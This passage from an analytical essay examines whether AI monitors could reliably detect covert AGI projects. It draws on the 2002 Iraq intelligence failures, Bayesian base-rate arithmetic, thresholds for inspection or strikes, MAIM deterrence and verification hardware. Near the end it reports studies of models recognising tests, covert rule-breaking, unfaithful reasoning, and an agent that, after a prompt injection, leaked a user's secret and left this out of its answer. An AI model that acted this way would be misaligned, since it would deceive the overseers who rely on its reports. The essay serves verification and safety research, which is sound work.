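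These explanations overlap. Assumptions and bad sources explain most of what the analysts believed in October 2002, while politics better explains what leaders told the public and perhaps what happened after the inspectors returned. Jervis finds it puzzling that neither country's intelligence services revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating and the inspectors were finding nothing. He conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming and had largely stopped doing serious, unbiased work. Asking analysts whether anyone had told them what to write would not reveal this kind of pressure.

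Better evidence, or better use of the existing evidence, would probably have changed the analysts' judgement. Without the tubes and Curveball, they would have had Iraq's history and some ambiguous purchases and trucks, which might have justified saying that Iraq could have kept a few weapons. This would have been much less likely to change Bush's or Blair's mind. It might have mattered more to Congress, Parliament and the allies, who had to decide whether to support them.

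### Would an AI monitor have made the same mistakes?

The answers here are reasoning from the errors of 2002 and are not findings.

A monitor would probably have caught the Niger forgeries, because it could have checked every date against a calendar and every title against a list of officials within seconds. But forgers can use AI too, and someone who invented a freight record for the cold-storage depot would make sure the weekday was right.

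A monitor would also be good at keeping track of bad sources. In 2002 analysts had to remember which report had come from the known fabricator, and in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic record of which finished papers relied on which sources. A monitor could keep that record and recalculate every affected conclusion as soon as a source was discredited. It could also count a hundred reports from Curveball as one source. This would be harder if several intelligence services passed on the same man's story while hiding his identity, and more than one service was receiving Curveball's reports.

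An AI monitor might avoid the error about the trucks or repeat it. It could easily divide the number of sightings by the number of pictures. But if it also suggested where satellites should look, it would tend to send them to places it already suspected. Unless its designers made it correct for this, the depot would seem busier every week only because satellites were photographing it more often.

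A monitor might well repeat the analysts' mistake of judging a witness by his story. Curveball convinced them because his account was detailed, technically sound and consistent with other information, some of it publicly available. An AI system reading his transcripts would apply much the same tests. The best reasons for doubt came from people who had met him or dealt with his handlers, and one handler had said he would officially deny everything. Doubts like these might never be entered in a database.

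A monitor could also repeat the analysts' circular reasoning without anyone noticing. The analysts concluded that the tubes were for a nuclear programme because they assumed Iraq had one, then cited the tubes as evidence of it. Similarly, a monitor that already rated a country as likely to be developing AGI covertly might for that reason classify a pattern of power use as AI training, then raise its estimate because of that classification. One remedy would be to have a separate system classify the power data with the country's identity removed.

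A monitor could explain away awkward facts more readily than the analysts explained away the wall, because a language model can produce many explanations within seconds. If inspectors found no chips at the depot, the monitor might suggest that the operators had moved them at night. The owners could guard against this by having the monitor state, before an inspection, how far its 90 per cent estimate would fall if the hall was empty. If American analysts had done the same in November 2002, they would have had to lower their estimate as the inspectors' reports came in, or openly refuse to.

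An AI monitor could also make dissent harder to see. Anyone who read the full National Intelligence Estimate could learn that the State Department's analysts disagreed, because they belonged to a separate institution whose chief could insist on including their view. A single monitor would produce a single figure, and running several would reveal disagreement only if they did not share the same flaws.

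A monitor would have no career to protect, but its owner could still rephrase the question until the monitor gave the answer the owner wanted, or publish the conclusion without the caveats, much as the CIA's public paper left out caveats in 2002. Either would be riskier for the owner if other governments held copies of the monitor's original answers and the instructions it was given.

None of these improvements would help much with a leader who had already decided. Jervis notes that Britain and the United States made no real attempt to convince Saddam that he would survive if he disarmed, although such threats work only if the other side also believes it will be spared for complying. The owners of a cold store would likewise have little reason to admit inspectors if they expected sanctions or bombing even after the inspectors confirmed that it held only fish.

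## How likely an alarm is to be true, and how sure a government must be to act

A government that receives the report on the depot has to judge how likely the accusation is to be true, and whether that is likely enough for the step it is considering. It could reasonably ask for an inspection on evidence far too weak to justify an air strike. Simple arithmetic helps with both judgements. Nobody has measured a real monitor, so the figures in the worked examples are illustrative.

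### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a monitor watches 2,000 sites, one of which houses a covert AGI project. It flags 90 per cent of sites that house such a project and 1 per cent of sites that don't (its false-positive rate). The monitor would then raise about 20 false alarms from the other 1,999 sites and at most one true alarm, so the probability that a flagged site houses a covert project is only about 4 per cent.

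The figure is low because of the base rate, which is how common guilty sites are among all the sites that the monitor examines. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, takes the base rate into account. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The alarm's ratio is 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 90. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again by its own ratio.

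| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of guilt afterwards | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1,999 | 0.05% |
| The monitor's alarm | 90 | 1 to 22 | 4% |
| An independent source agrees | 20 | 1 to 1.1 | 47% |
| Inspectors report forbidden chips | 50 | 45 to 1 | 98% |

The independent source might be a customs service that traced crates of chips to the site. The last row assumes that inspectors would report forbidden chips at 95 per cent of guilty sites and wrongly report them at 1.9 per cent of innocent ones. Under the same assumptions, if the inspectors found nothing, the probability would fall back from 47 per cent to about 4 per cent.

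Engineers who wanted to improve this monitor should work on reducing its false alarms. If it caught every guilty site, the chance that an alarm was true would rise only from 4 per cent to 5. If it instead flagged one innocent site in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, that chance would rise to 31 per cent. Such a low false-alarm rate would be hard to establish, though, because even a monitor that raised no false alarms at 2,000 innocent sites could, at 95 per cent confidence, have a rate of up to 0.15 per cent.

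The number of guilty sites is even harder to know. If 20 of the 2,000 were guilty, a flagged site would be guilty 48 per cent of the time, and if 200 were, 91 per cent. If there were only a one in ten chance that any covert project existed, a flagged site would be guilty less than half of one per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million frontier chips whose owners Epoch AI has not identified, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those would fill 200 depots, which gives a rough ceiling on the number of covert projects. Most of the chips are probably in ordinary businesses, so the real number is likely to be far lower, but chip counts aren't enough to work out how much lower.

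The depot report gave a 90 per cent probability of guilt, which is different from catching 90 per cent of guilty sites. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 1,999 before the alarm, the evidence would have to be about 18,000 times more probable at a guilty depot than at an innocent one to justify that figure. Officials should ask what base rate the monitor used. If it was trained on examples in which half the sites were guilty, and still used that proportion, it would report 90 per cent on evidence only 9 times more probable at a guilty site than at an innocent one. Among the 2,000 real sites, the same evidence would put the probability of the depot's guilt below half of one per cent.

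### A second source, or the same one twice

Multiplying the ratios works only if the sources are independent, so that an innocent explanation that misled one would not also mislead the other. Suppose the monitor flagged the depot because of its new cooling units, and an allied agency then looks at the same satellite pictures. If the accusation is true, the ally will agree with the monitor perhaps 90 per cent of the time. But if the owners have merely enlarged the freezers, the ally will still agree perhaps 45 per cent of the time, because the same pictures can mislead it too. The ally's agreement therefore has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability from 4 per cent to 8 per cent. A minister who mistook it for independent evidence with a ratio of 20 would put the probability at 47 per cent.

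The mistake would carry over to the next piece of evidence. An inspection result with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the correct probability to 82 per cent, but the minister would believe it was 98 per cent.

A government should judge each new piece of evidence by how probable it would be at an innocent site *that had already triggered the alarm*. By this test, some evidence is less varied than it looks. Bigger freezers would raise both the depot's heat output and its electricity use, so a heat sensor and a power meter are closer to one source than two. Scher and Thiergart list human sources, power-grid analysis and intercepted communications as separate ways of finding secret AI work, and these would usually fail for different reasons. For example, a technician who has worked in the building knows whether it contains freezers.

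### How much a refusal should count

If the accused government turns the inspectors away, that is also evidence. Guilty governments would usually refuse, say 90 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of innocent ones would also refuse, because they have military secrets or resent the demand, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which raises the probability of guilt from 47 per cent to 57. A second refusal for the same reason would add almost nothing.

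The ratio would be much higher if inspections were routine. If only 5 per cent of innocent governments refused them, the ratio would be 18, and the 47 per cent would rise to 94. States that want a refusal to count as evidence should therefore get used to admitting inspectors before anyone accuses them. Between hostile states, past cases suggest a ratio nearer to 1. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years when it had no weapons left to hide, and North Korea bargained for months over access to tunnels that were empty.

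Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, draw a stronger conclusion from such behaviour. If a rival protects its AI project against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency while other states escalate, they expect those states to have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Their scenario involves a long series of warnings, which should count as stronger evidence than a single refusal of access. But a state whose laboratories had just been sabotaged would have an innocent reason to protect them.

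The accused government's explanation may be more informative than its refusal. Baker and colleagues note that it could be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. The operator of a real cold store should easily be able to provide customer records, invoices and evidence of the fish stored there.

### The threshold for acting

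Let *p* be the probability that the accused state is guilty. Let *W* be the cost of acting against it if it is innocent, and *M* the cost of sparing it if it is guilty. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*)

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 91 per cent if acting wrongly is ten times as bad as holding back wrongly. The next table sets *M* at 100 and uses a guessed value of *W* for each of four steps.

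| Step | *W* | Threshold | Evidence in the example that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | 2 | 2% | The alarm alone |
| Impose sanctions | 50 | 33% | The alarm and an independent source |
| Sabotage the site | 300 | 75% | Both, and an inspection that found chips |
| Attack it with missiles or aircraft | 1,900 | 95% | The same, by a small margin |

*M* should include only the harm the step would prevent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than end it, because developers can return to the last undamaged version of their model. It adds that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If sabotage would prevent only a quarter of the harm, *M* falls to 25 and the threshold rises from 75 per cent to 92 per cent.

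*W* should include the harm to the innocent state, but a government may count only the harm it would suffer itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that many attacks on AI projects, such as cyberattacks and assassinations, could remain covert. A saboteur that expected to escape blame might set its own *W* at 30 instead of 300, which would lower its threshold to 23 per cent. It would then be ready to sabotage the depot even when the alarm was probably false.

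A monitor that reports to several governments makes this worse, because the government that needs the least certainty can act without waiting for the others. Israel and the United States agreed that the building at Al Kibar was a nuclear reactor, but Israel felt more threatened and bombed it.

### The one per cent doctrine

In November 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

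As a rule for acting, this implies that *M* is at least 99 times *W*. That is reasonable for a response that does little harm, such as questioning the scientists. If a government applied the rule to air strikes, it would bomb all 21 sites the monitor flagged, and about 20 of them would be innocent.

The result gets stranger as *M* grows. If *M* is 10 million, to represent something close to human extinction, the threshold for an attack falls to about 0.02 per cent. Each of the 2,000 sites has a 0.05 per cent chance of being guilty before the monitor examines it, so under the formula the government should bomb all of them without using a monitor.

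Some people do think *M* is that large. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that societies take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for a costly general precaution, such as the halt they propose, but a much weaker one for bombing one building. By the figures they use, the depot's chips, running at half speed, would do about as much computing in three weeks as went into the existing models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Better algorithms could make the depot's model more capable than those, and there might be twenty such depots, but destroying this one would remove only a small part of the risk of extinction.

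A wrongful attack can also be catastrophic. If the accused state has nuclear weapons, *W* includes the chance of nuclear war, and the threshold depends on the ratio of two enormous numbers that nobody can estimate well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear power would gain by striking first. The prize has to be worth at least

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

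where *I* is the cost of the attack, *π* the chance that it disarms the enemy, and *D* the damage if it fails. With an even chance of success and *I* at 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the required prize from 120 to 1,020. The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which it assumes that the winner would dominate everyone and that a winner who lost control of its AI would ruin the others too, so that waiting offers no safety. But a government that bombs a nuclear power's data centre has not escaped the first situation, because the other side can still retaliate.

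The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence. If he is right, a state that fell behind would keep its nuclear deterrent, which lowers *M*, and attacking the leader would remain extremely dangerous, which keeps *W* high. But leaders may not share his view, and Mueller stresses that they act on what they believe about AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that even unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack.

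An accused state might be able to lower its accuser's estimate of *M* without proving its innocence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, even if it had AI that enabled it to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American assurances would comfort Russia, for example.

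The formula also makes drastic action look better than it should, because it compares that action with doing nothing. An attack has to be better than the best less drastic step. If inspecting the depot and confiscating its chips would remove 95 of the 100 units of harm, bombing it could prevent only the remaining 5, and the threshold for bombing would be 99.7 per cent.

### Threatening sabotage as a deterrent

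Some strategists want states to threaten sabotage openly, before anyone has agreed to limit AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would wreck the project before it was finished, and that a state that expected this would not try. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, eventually, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

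Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that something like MAIM may come about by default. Its precedents are the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Such an arrangement would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could sabotage them.

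The main objection is that governments may not be able to see well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be preparation for a national cloud-computing service. The United States could also miss a new model design that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and its developers credited better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the most obvious limits of comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

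Arnold is more worried that each side knows the other may be mistaken. If a government expects its rival to wrongly conclude that there has been a breakthrough and attack, it has a reason to attack first.

The proposal's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. MIRI objects that a foreign government would need access to the laboratory to know whether this was happening. Under the proposal, the government would gain that access by threatening sabotage, but the threat works only if the government can already tell when the line has been crossed. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, as its draft treaty does. That earlier line suits a monitor that is better at finding buildings than at judging what happens inside them.

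In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left. The frightened state would then have to choose between doing nothing and launching a missile strike, the step that requires the most certainty.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to discuss their red lines, agree on an order of escalation and build up verification, so that a frightened government has other options before it fires missiles. They are right about where the danger comes from, but a government that has already prepared its sabotage can act on a false alarm within hours. Without those preparations, it would have time to discover the mistake.

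A monitor could provide some of the visibility that MAIM lacks. But at the rates in the worked example, it would also give each side about twenty false alarms for every true one, and each alarm would be a reason to sabotage the other side. It would make MAIM safer only if both sides had agreed to check alarms before acting on them.

### Standards of proof between states

The International Court of Justice has never expressed its standard of proof as a number, but it requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, it said that charges of exceptional gravity required "fully conclusive" evidence. In 2003 it ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. Some of the attacks followed the mining of a US frigate in 1988. The court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept the attacks as self-defence.

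An older case resembles the depot more closely. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, in the Corfu Channel. Britain could not show who had laid them, and the court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines simply because they were in its territory. But it accepted that a state in Britain's position cannot collect direct evidence in another state's territory, and allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Because Albania watched the channel so closely, the court concluded in 1949 that it must have known about the mines. By the same reasoning, it would be easier to infer that the host government knew about the depot if its inspectors visited every warehouse in the district.

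The court also drew no conclusion from Britain's refusal to hand over certain naval orders, which Britain said were secret. It ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines, without permission, to collect evidence.

Judges can take years over such questions, usually after the damage is done, but the draft treaty would have governments decide quickly. Its two standards, "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for an attack, sound almost the same. In the worked example, however, a government needs to be at least 2 per cent sure to inspect and 95 per cent sure to strike. Negotiators should choose terms that make this difference clearer.

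### Whether inspectors would arrive in time

A government can safely require a high degree of certainty before using force only if inspectors can reach the site before the project succeeds. Recent predictions put superintelligent AI much sooner than earlier ones did. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that it could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He cited OpenAI's internal models, which had solved several math problems that had been open for decades, but added that AI still fails at some things people find easy. In November 2026, experts said superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, according to the headline of Defense One's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

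Other estimates are later. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though forecasts have since moved earlier.

These dates are for an open race on the world's largest computers. The depot has about one in four thousand of the world's frontier chips, so on its own it would advance far more slowly. It would be more dangerous if its owners had stolen a model already close to AGI, because only the last step would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", so theft is a serious possibility.

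Estimates differ on how long that last step would take. David Abecassis has argued that an intelligence recursion could finish in days to weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. The draft treaty that Abecassis helped write allows for a feedback loop lasting months or a few years.

The disagreement matters because a government that inspects first risks only the harm that might become irreversible while it waits. Suppose it puts *M* at 1 million, more than 500 times the harm of a wrongful attack. The simple threshold is then 0.2 per cent, and the monitor's alarm, which has a 4 per cent chance of being true, seems to justify bombing. An immediate attack has an expected harm of about 1,800, because the site is probably innocent. If the inspection takes ten days, waiting has a higher expected harm only if a guilty project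 has at least a 4 per cent chance of becoming unstoppable in that time. A project that might succeed at any time over the next year has a chance of about 3 per cent, so the government should wait. If it might succeed at any time in the next month, the chance is a third, and the calculation favours the attack. With *M* at 10 million, it favours the attack in both cases, unless the government also raises *W* to allow for nuclear retaliation.

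Earlier evidence would ease some of this pressure. A seabed cluster like the one Teague and colleagues studied would be easier to spot during construction than in operation. An alarm during construction could come months before the first training run, when a government can tolerate being wrong for a few weeks.

If a site is already running, other governments could ask the host to limit the site's electricity until inspectors arrive. Holding the depot to the 1.5 MW it used before its consumption rose would leave enough power for the original freezers but not for five thousand chips. Satellites could check whether the new cooling fans had stopped. An innocent owner who had recently enlarged the freezers might lose some fish, and the accusers could offer in advance to pay for them.

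## Whether the monitor could be shown to be honest and untampered with

A false-positive rate from tests is useful only if governments tested the same monitor that wrote the report on the depot, and if the records it read were genuine. Apart from ordinary mistakes, a monitor that usually works could make a false accusation in four ways.

| Fault | How it might look at the depot | What would expose it |
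|---|---|---|
| Someone forged the inputs | The freight records for the forty crates are fake | The shipping line's own copy differs, or the records have no valid signature |
| The owner tuned the monitor | It rates the same power use as more suspicious in a rival country | Its verdict changes when testers change only the name of the country |
| An outsider altered the monitor | A hacker has changed the model since inspectors approved it | The running software does not match the approved copy |
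| The AI itself misreports | Its report cites a customs record that it never opened | A log of its actions contradicts the report, or analysts who rework the data reach a different result |

Any of these faults could also hide a real project by turning an accusation into a clean report. Misreporting by the AI would be the hardest to catch, because the software would match the approved copy and the inputs would be genuine.

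### Proving where the evidence came from

A sensor can sign its data the way a chip would sign an attestation. Suppose a camera photographs trucks outside a warehouse. It computes a hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture and that cannot be used to reconstruct it. It then signs the hash and the time with its secret key. Everyone who later handles the picture adds a signed entry containing the previous entry's hash, so nobody can change or remove an entry without invalidating the entries after it. This gives the picture a chain of custody, like the one police keep for a blood sample.

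*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes such a chain for weapons, a "Warhead Passport" that covers a warhead's whole life. The owner hands over only hashes, which commit it to its records without revealing them. A rival can later demand selected entries and check them against the hashes. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement in which a state commits to its full account at the start and reveals it gradually as talks progress.

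If the depot really stored fish, its owners could use this method to protect themselves. They could deposit a hash of their invoices and electricity bills every month, then reveal the records for the relevant months if anyone accused them. Other governments would know that the owners had not written the invoices after the accusation, although the owners might have been writing false ones all along.

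Signatures in general show that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but not that the record was true to begin with. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, advises assuming that a state with enough will and resources could find a way to deceive inspectors. The best way to expose a forged freight record is therefore to compare it with the copies held by the shipping line and the customs services, since a forger would have to change all of them. Of the nine items of evidence against the depot in the imagined dossier, only the chips' location reports are signed.

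### Keeping the evidence apart from the verdict

Another government can do little with the monitor's verdict alone except accept or reject it. Other people can repeat the analysis if the monitor's owner also keeps the raw data, unchanged and separate from the AI's conclusions.

In June 2026, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposed a system that relies on this separation. It is a working draft from MIRI and deals with declared data centres, but the same principle could apply to a monitor. The system would work as follows:

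1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of the traffic that passes through. Nobody can reprogram these devices, which leaves little for a hacker to attack.
2. The host and the foreign government both receive the hashes, while the host keeps the traffic itself.
3. The foreign government later picks some of the hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers on its own premises.
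4. Those computers confirm the match, repeat the original computation and judge whether it broke a rule.
5. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

A host that cannot supply the matching data fails the check, whatever the data would have shown. Analysts can also re-examine old records with better software, so cheating that goes undetected now could be discovered later.

Repeating an AI computation exactly is hard because small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the host records details such as the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. The monitor's owner would also have to keep the exact model, instructions, settings and inputs behind each report. If a report gave a 90 per cent probability of a covert project and the rerun gave 40, someone must have changed something. But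 if the owner had biased the monitor from the start, every rerun would reproduce the bias. Other governments would need to analyse the raw data with their own models or people to expose it.

Random checks work well against widespread cheating. If a host has falsified 1 per cent of its records, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, but if it has falsified one in a million, 3,000 checks have a 0.3 per cent chance. Governments should therefore check every record that an accusation depends on, even if the random checks found nothing wrong.

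Governments would also need to know that the model they tested was the model in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that customers generally could not verify this from public documents and standard access. The monitor's owner could let other governments compare the hash of the running model with that of the approved one, but they would have to trust the computer that reported the hash.

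### Equipment that two rivals must both trust

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this problem for decades. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, inspectors can measure its radiation, but the measurement could reveal how the warhead works. They can use an information barrier, which takes the measurement but displays only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

Tolk (2007), of Sandia National Laboratories, separates two requirements for such a device. The inspectors need authentication, which is assurance that the device works as specified and that nobody has modified it. The host needs certification, which is assurance that the device will not leak secrets. The two conflict in practice because each side would like to be the last to examine the device in private, which would leave the other side wondering what had been done to it.

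In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron look for a way to satisfy both sides at once. One approach is to make several identical copies of the measurement system. The inspectors take some home to examine, and the two sides keep others as spares under a joint seal. They test the copy chosen for use together before using it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a different design, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Each side then reads the result through its own equipment.

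Engineers have built several devices of this kind. One example cited by Cankaya is CIVET, which analyses radiation data with jointly developed software on simple hardware and gives inspectors only a yes or no. Britain and Norway began jointly developing a cheap, simple barrier in 2007, according to the UK government. But progress has been slow even between allies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) described 15 years of joint work with Britain as a basis for developing advanced equipment, which suggests that much of that equipment did not yet exist. Cankaya also cites a review that found no accepted way to prove an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

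An AI monitor would be far more complicated than a radiation detector. Experts can read every line of a short program, but nobody can rule out a bias or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) by reading the billions of numbers in a large AI model. Building the monitor jointly would still help. The United States and China could choose the training data together, keep hashes of it and rerun parts of the training to confirm that it happened as recorded. This would make it hard for either country to tune the monitor without the other noticing. It would not rule out a backdoor, and Cankaya lists detecting backdoors among the unsolved problems.

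For the hardware, Cankaya advises using three computers rather than trying to build a chip that both rivals trust. The host, the foreign government and a third party would each supply one, using different suppliers and different software. All three computers would receive the same data, and no verdict would be released until their outputs matched. The only parts that both rivals would have to inspect are simple ones, such as the glass splitters that send the same light signal to each computer.

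The accused state could block a verdict by making its computer disagree. That would look suspicious, but a faulty component could have the same effect. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation procedure for deciding whether the cause was a technical error or deliberate cheating, but does not specify one. That decision would be partly political, and the depot's host would presumably always blame a faulty component.

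### Two monitors built by rivals

States that do not trust each other usually do their own checking. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in agreements between two parties, and under 58 of those mechanisms the parties inspect each other. In agreements with more members, only 53 per cent of mechanisms work this way, and the rest use a treaty body or an outside organisation. Separate American and Chinese monitors would fit the usual pattern between rivals, and the draft treaty's parallel verification efforts could accommodate them.

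With separate American and Chinese monitors, neither country would have to trust the other's software. If Washington had tuned its monitor to accuse China, the Chinese monitor would not share that bias. Agreement between the monitors would be most convincing when one of them accused its own country, because that country would probably try to prevent such an accusation. If both accused a third country, that would also be good evidence, although Washington and Beijing might both want to keep other countries from developing AGI.

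The two monitors could still make the same mistakes. Under the draft treaty both governments would receive the technical body's data, so one forged declaration could mislead both monitors. Their developers might also have trained them on the same public text and satellite pictures. Suppose each monitor surveys 2,000 innocent sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, they will both flag the same site only about once in every five surveys. If half of each monitor's false alarms have a cause that also misleads the other, they will both flag about ten of the same sites in every survey.

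Engineers could measure this overlap by giving both monitors the same innocent cases and comparing their mistakes. They could also have each monitor list its evidence before seeing the other's report, which would show whether both accusations depended on the same record.

Disagreement would often be more useful. If the American monitor accused the depot and the Chinese one cleared it, analysts could remove one item of evidence at a time to see which item caused the difference. They might discover a forgery or a biased rule for interpreting power use. They might also find that China had withheld a record, which would be better evidence about China's conduct than about the depot.

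### Tests on planted cases

Another way to test the monitor is to see whether it detects a disguised data centre. A team independent of the monitor's owner could borrow a lawful data centre, file paperwork describing it as a refrigerated warehouse, and record whether the monitor raised an alarm. The team would also need to include real refrigerated warehouses, since a monitor that accused every building would pass if the test included only disguised data centres.

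If the monitor found all of 30 planted sites, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than one in ten sites *of the same kind*. But 30 realistic sites would be expensive. The chips for a single depot would cost more than $150 million at 2025 prices, so the testers would have to borrow them. Fictional dossiers would be much cheaper, but they would test only how well the monitor analysed evidence, not whether it could find any.

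Fictional dossiers are a good way to test whether the monitor reflects its owner's biases. Testers could give it two files that are identical except that one describes a depot in China and the other a depot in Canada. Some difference between its assessments might be legitimate, because a country's past behaviour is evidence, but the owner should be able to say in advance how large that difference ought to be. A rival should choose many of the cases, and the owner should not see them beforehand, because it could then train the monitor to pass.

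Daley recommends that testers agree in advance on the kinds of cheating they will simulate, disclose who funds them and have others repeat their work. For the most sensitive tests, he suggests a panel that both sides trust. It would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and their margins of error. Publishing these would let states outside the panel see how often the monitor failed. But the panel could test only the tricks its members had thought of, and a backdoor triggered by anything else would go unnoticed.

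### Evidence about the honesty of AI models

An AI might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that evaluations could not assess a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

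In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. A monitor could also have a good test record partly because it recognised the tests, and its owner might not know.

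Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this text is a reliable record of their motives. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the experiment shows that a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what determined its answer.

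Cankaya includes readable reasoning among the rules that states might agree on. To count as "monitorable", the reasoning would have to be necessary for the AI's task and accurately reflect its goals and actions. Showing that a particular model meets these conditions would be a research project in itself. Until then, a suspicious sentence in the monitor's reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning does little to show that the monitor is honest.

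The monitor could also mislead officials because someone else had manipulated it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user told an AI agent a secret and asked the agent not to share it. The agent then read a web page containing a malicious instruction and sent the secret to an outsider. Its final answer gave the opening hours the user wanted but did not mention the disclosure. The researchers' remedy was to make the system declare every outgoing message, before sending it, in a record the user could inspect later. This would stop the provider from concealing a leak, though some leaks could still occur.

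A similar log should record every file the monitor opens and every message it sends, and the monitor should not be able to edit the log. People could use the log to catch some false statements without understanding the monitor's motives, although it would not show why the monitor reached its conclusion.

AI models can also be too trusting. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten models decided how much confidential information to disclose. They disclosed more when a text claimed that their surroundings were secure. All ten disclosed less when a technical check of the surroundings failed, but a successful check had mixed effects, and a few models disclosed less after it. A monitor might similarly believe a forged document because the document confidently states its origin. Ordinary software should therefore check the signatures, since this needs no judgement,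 and pass only the result to the AI.

### An AI inspector that releases one answer

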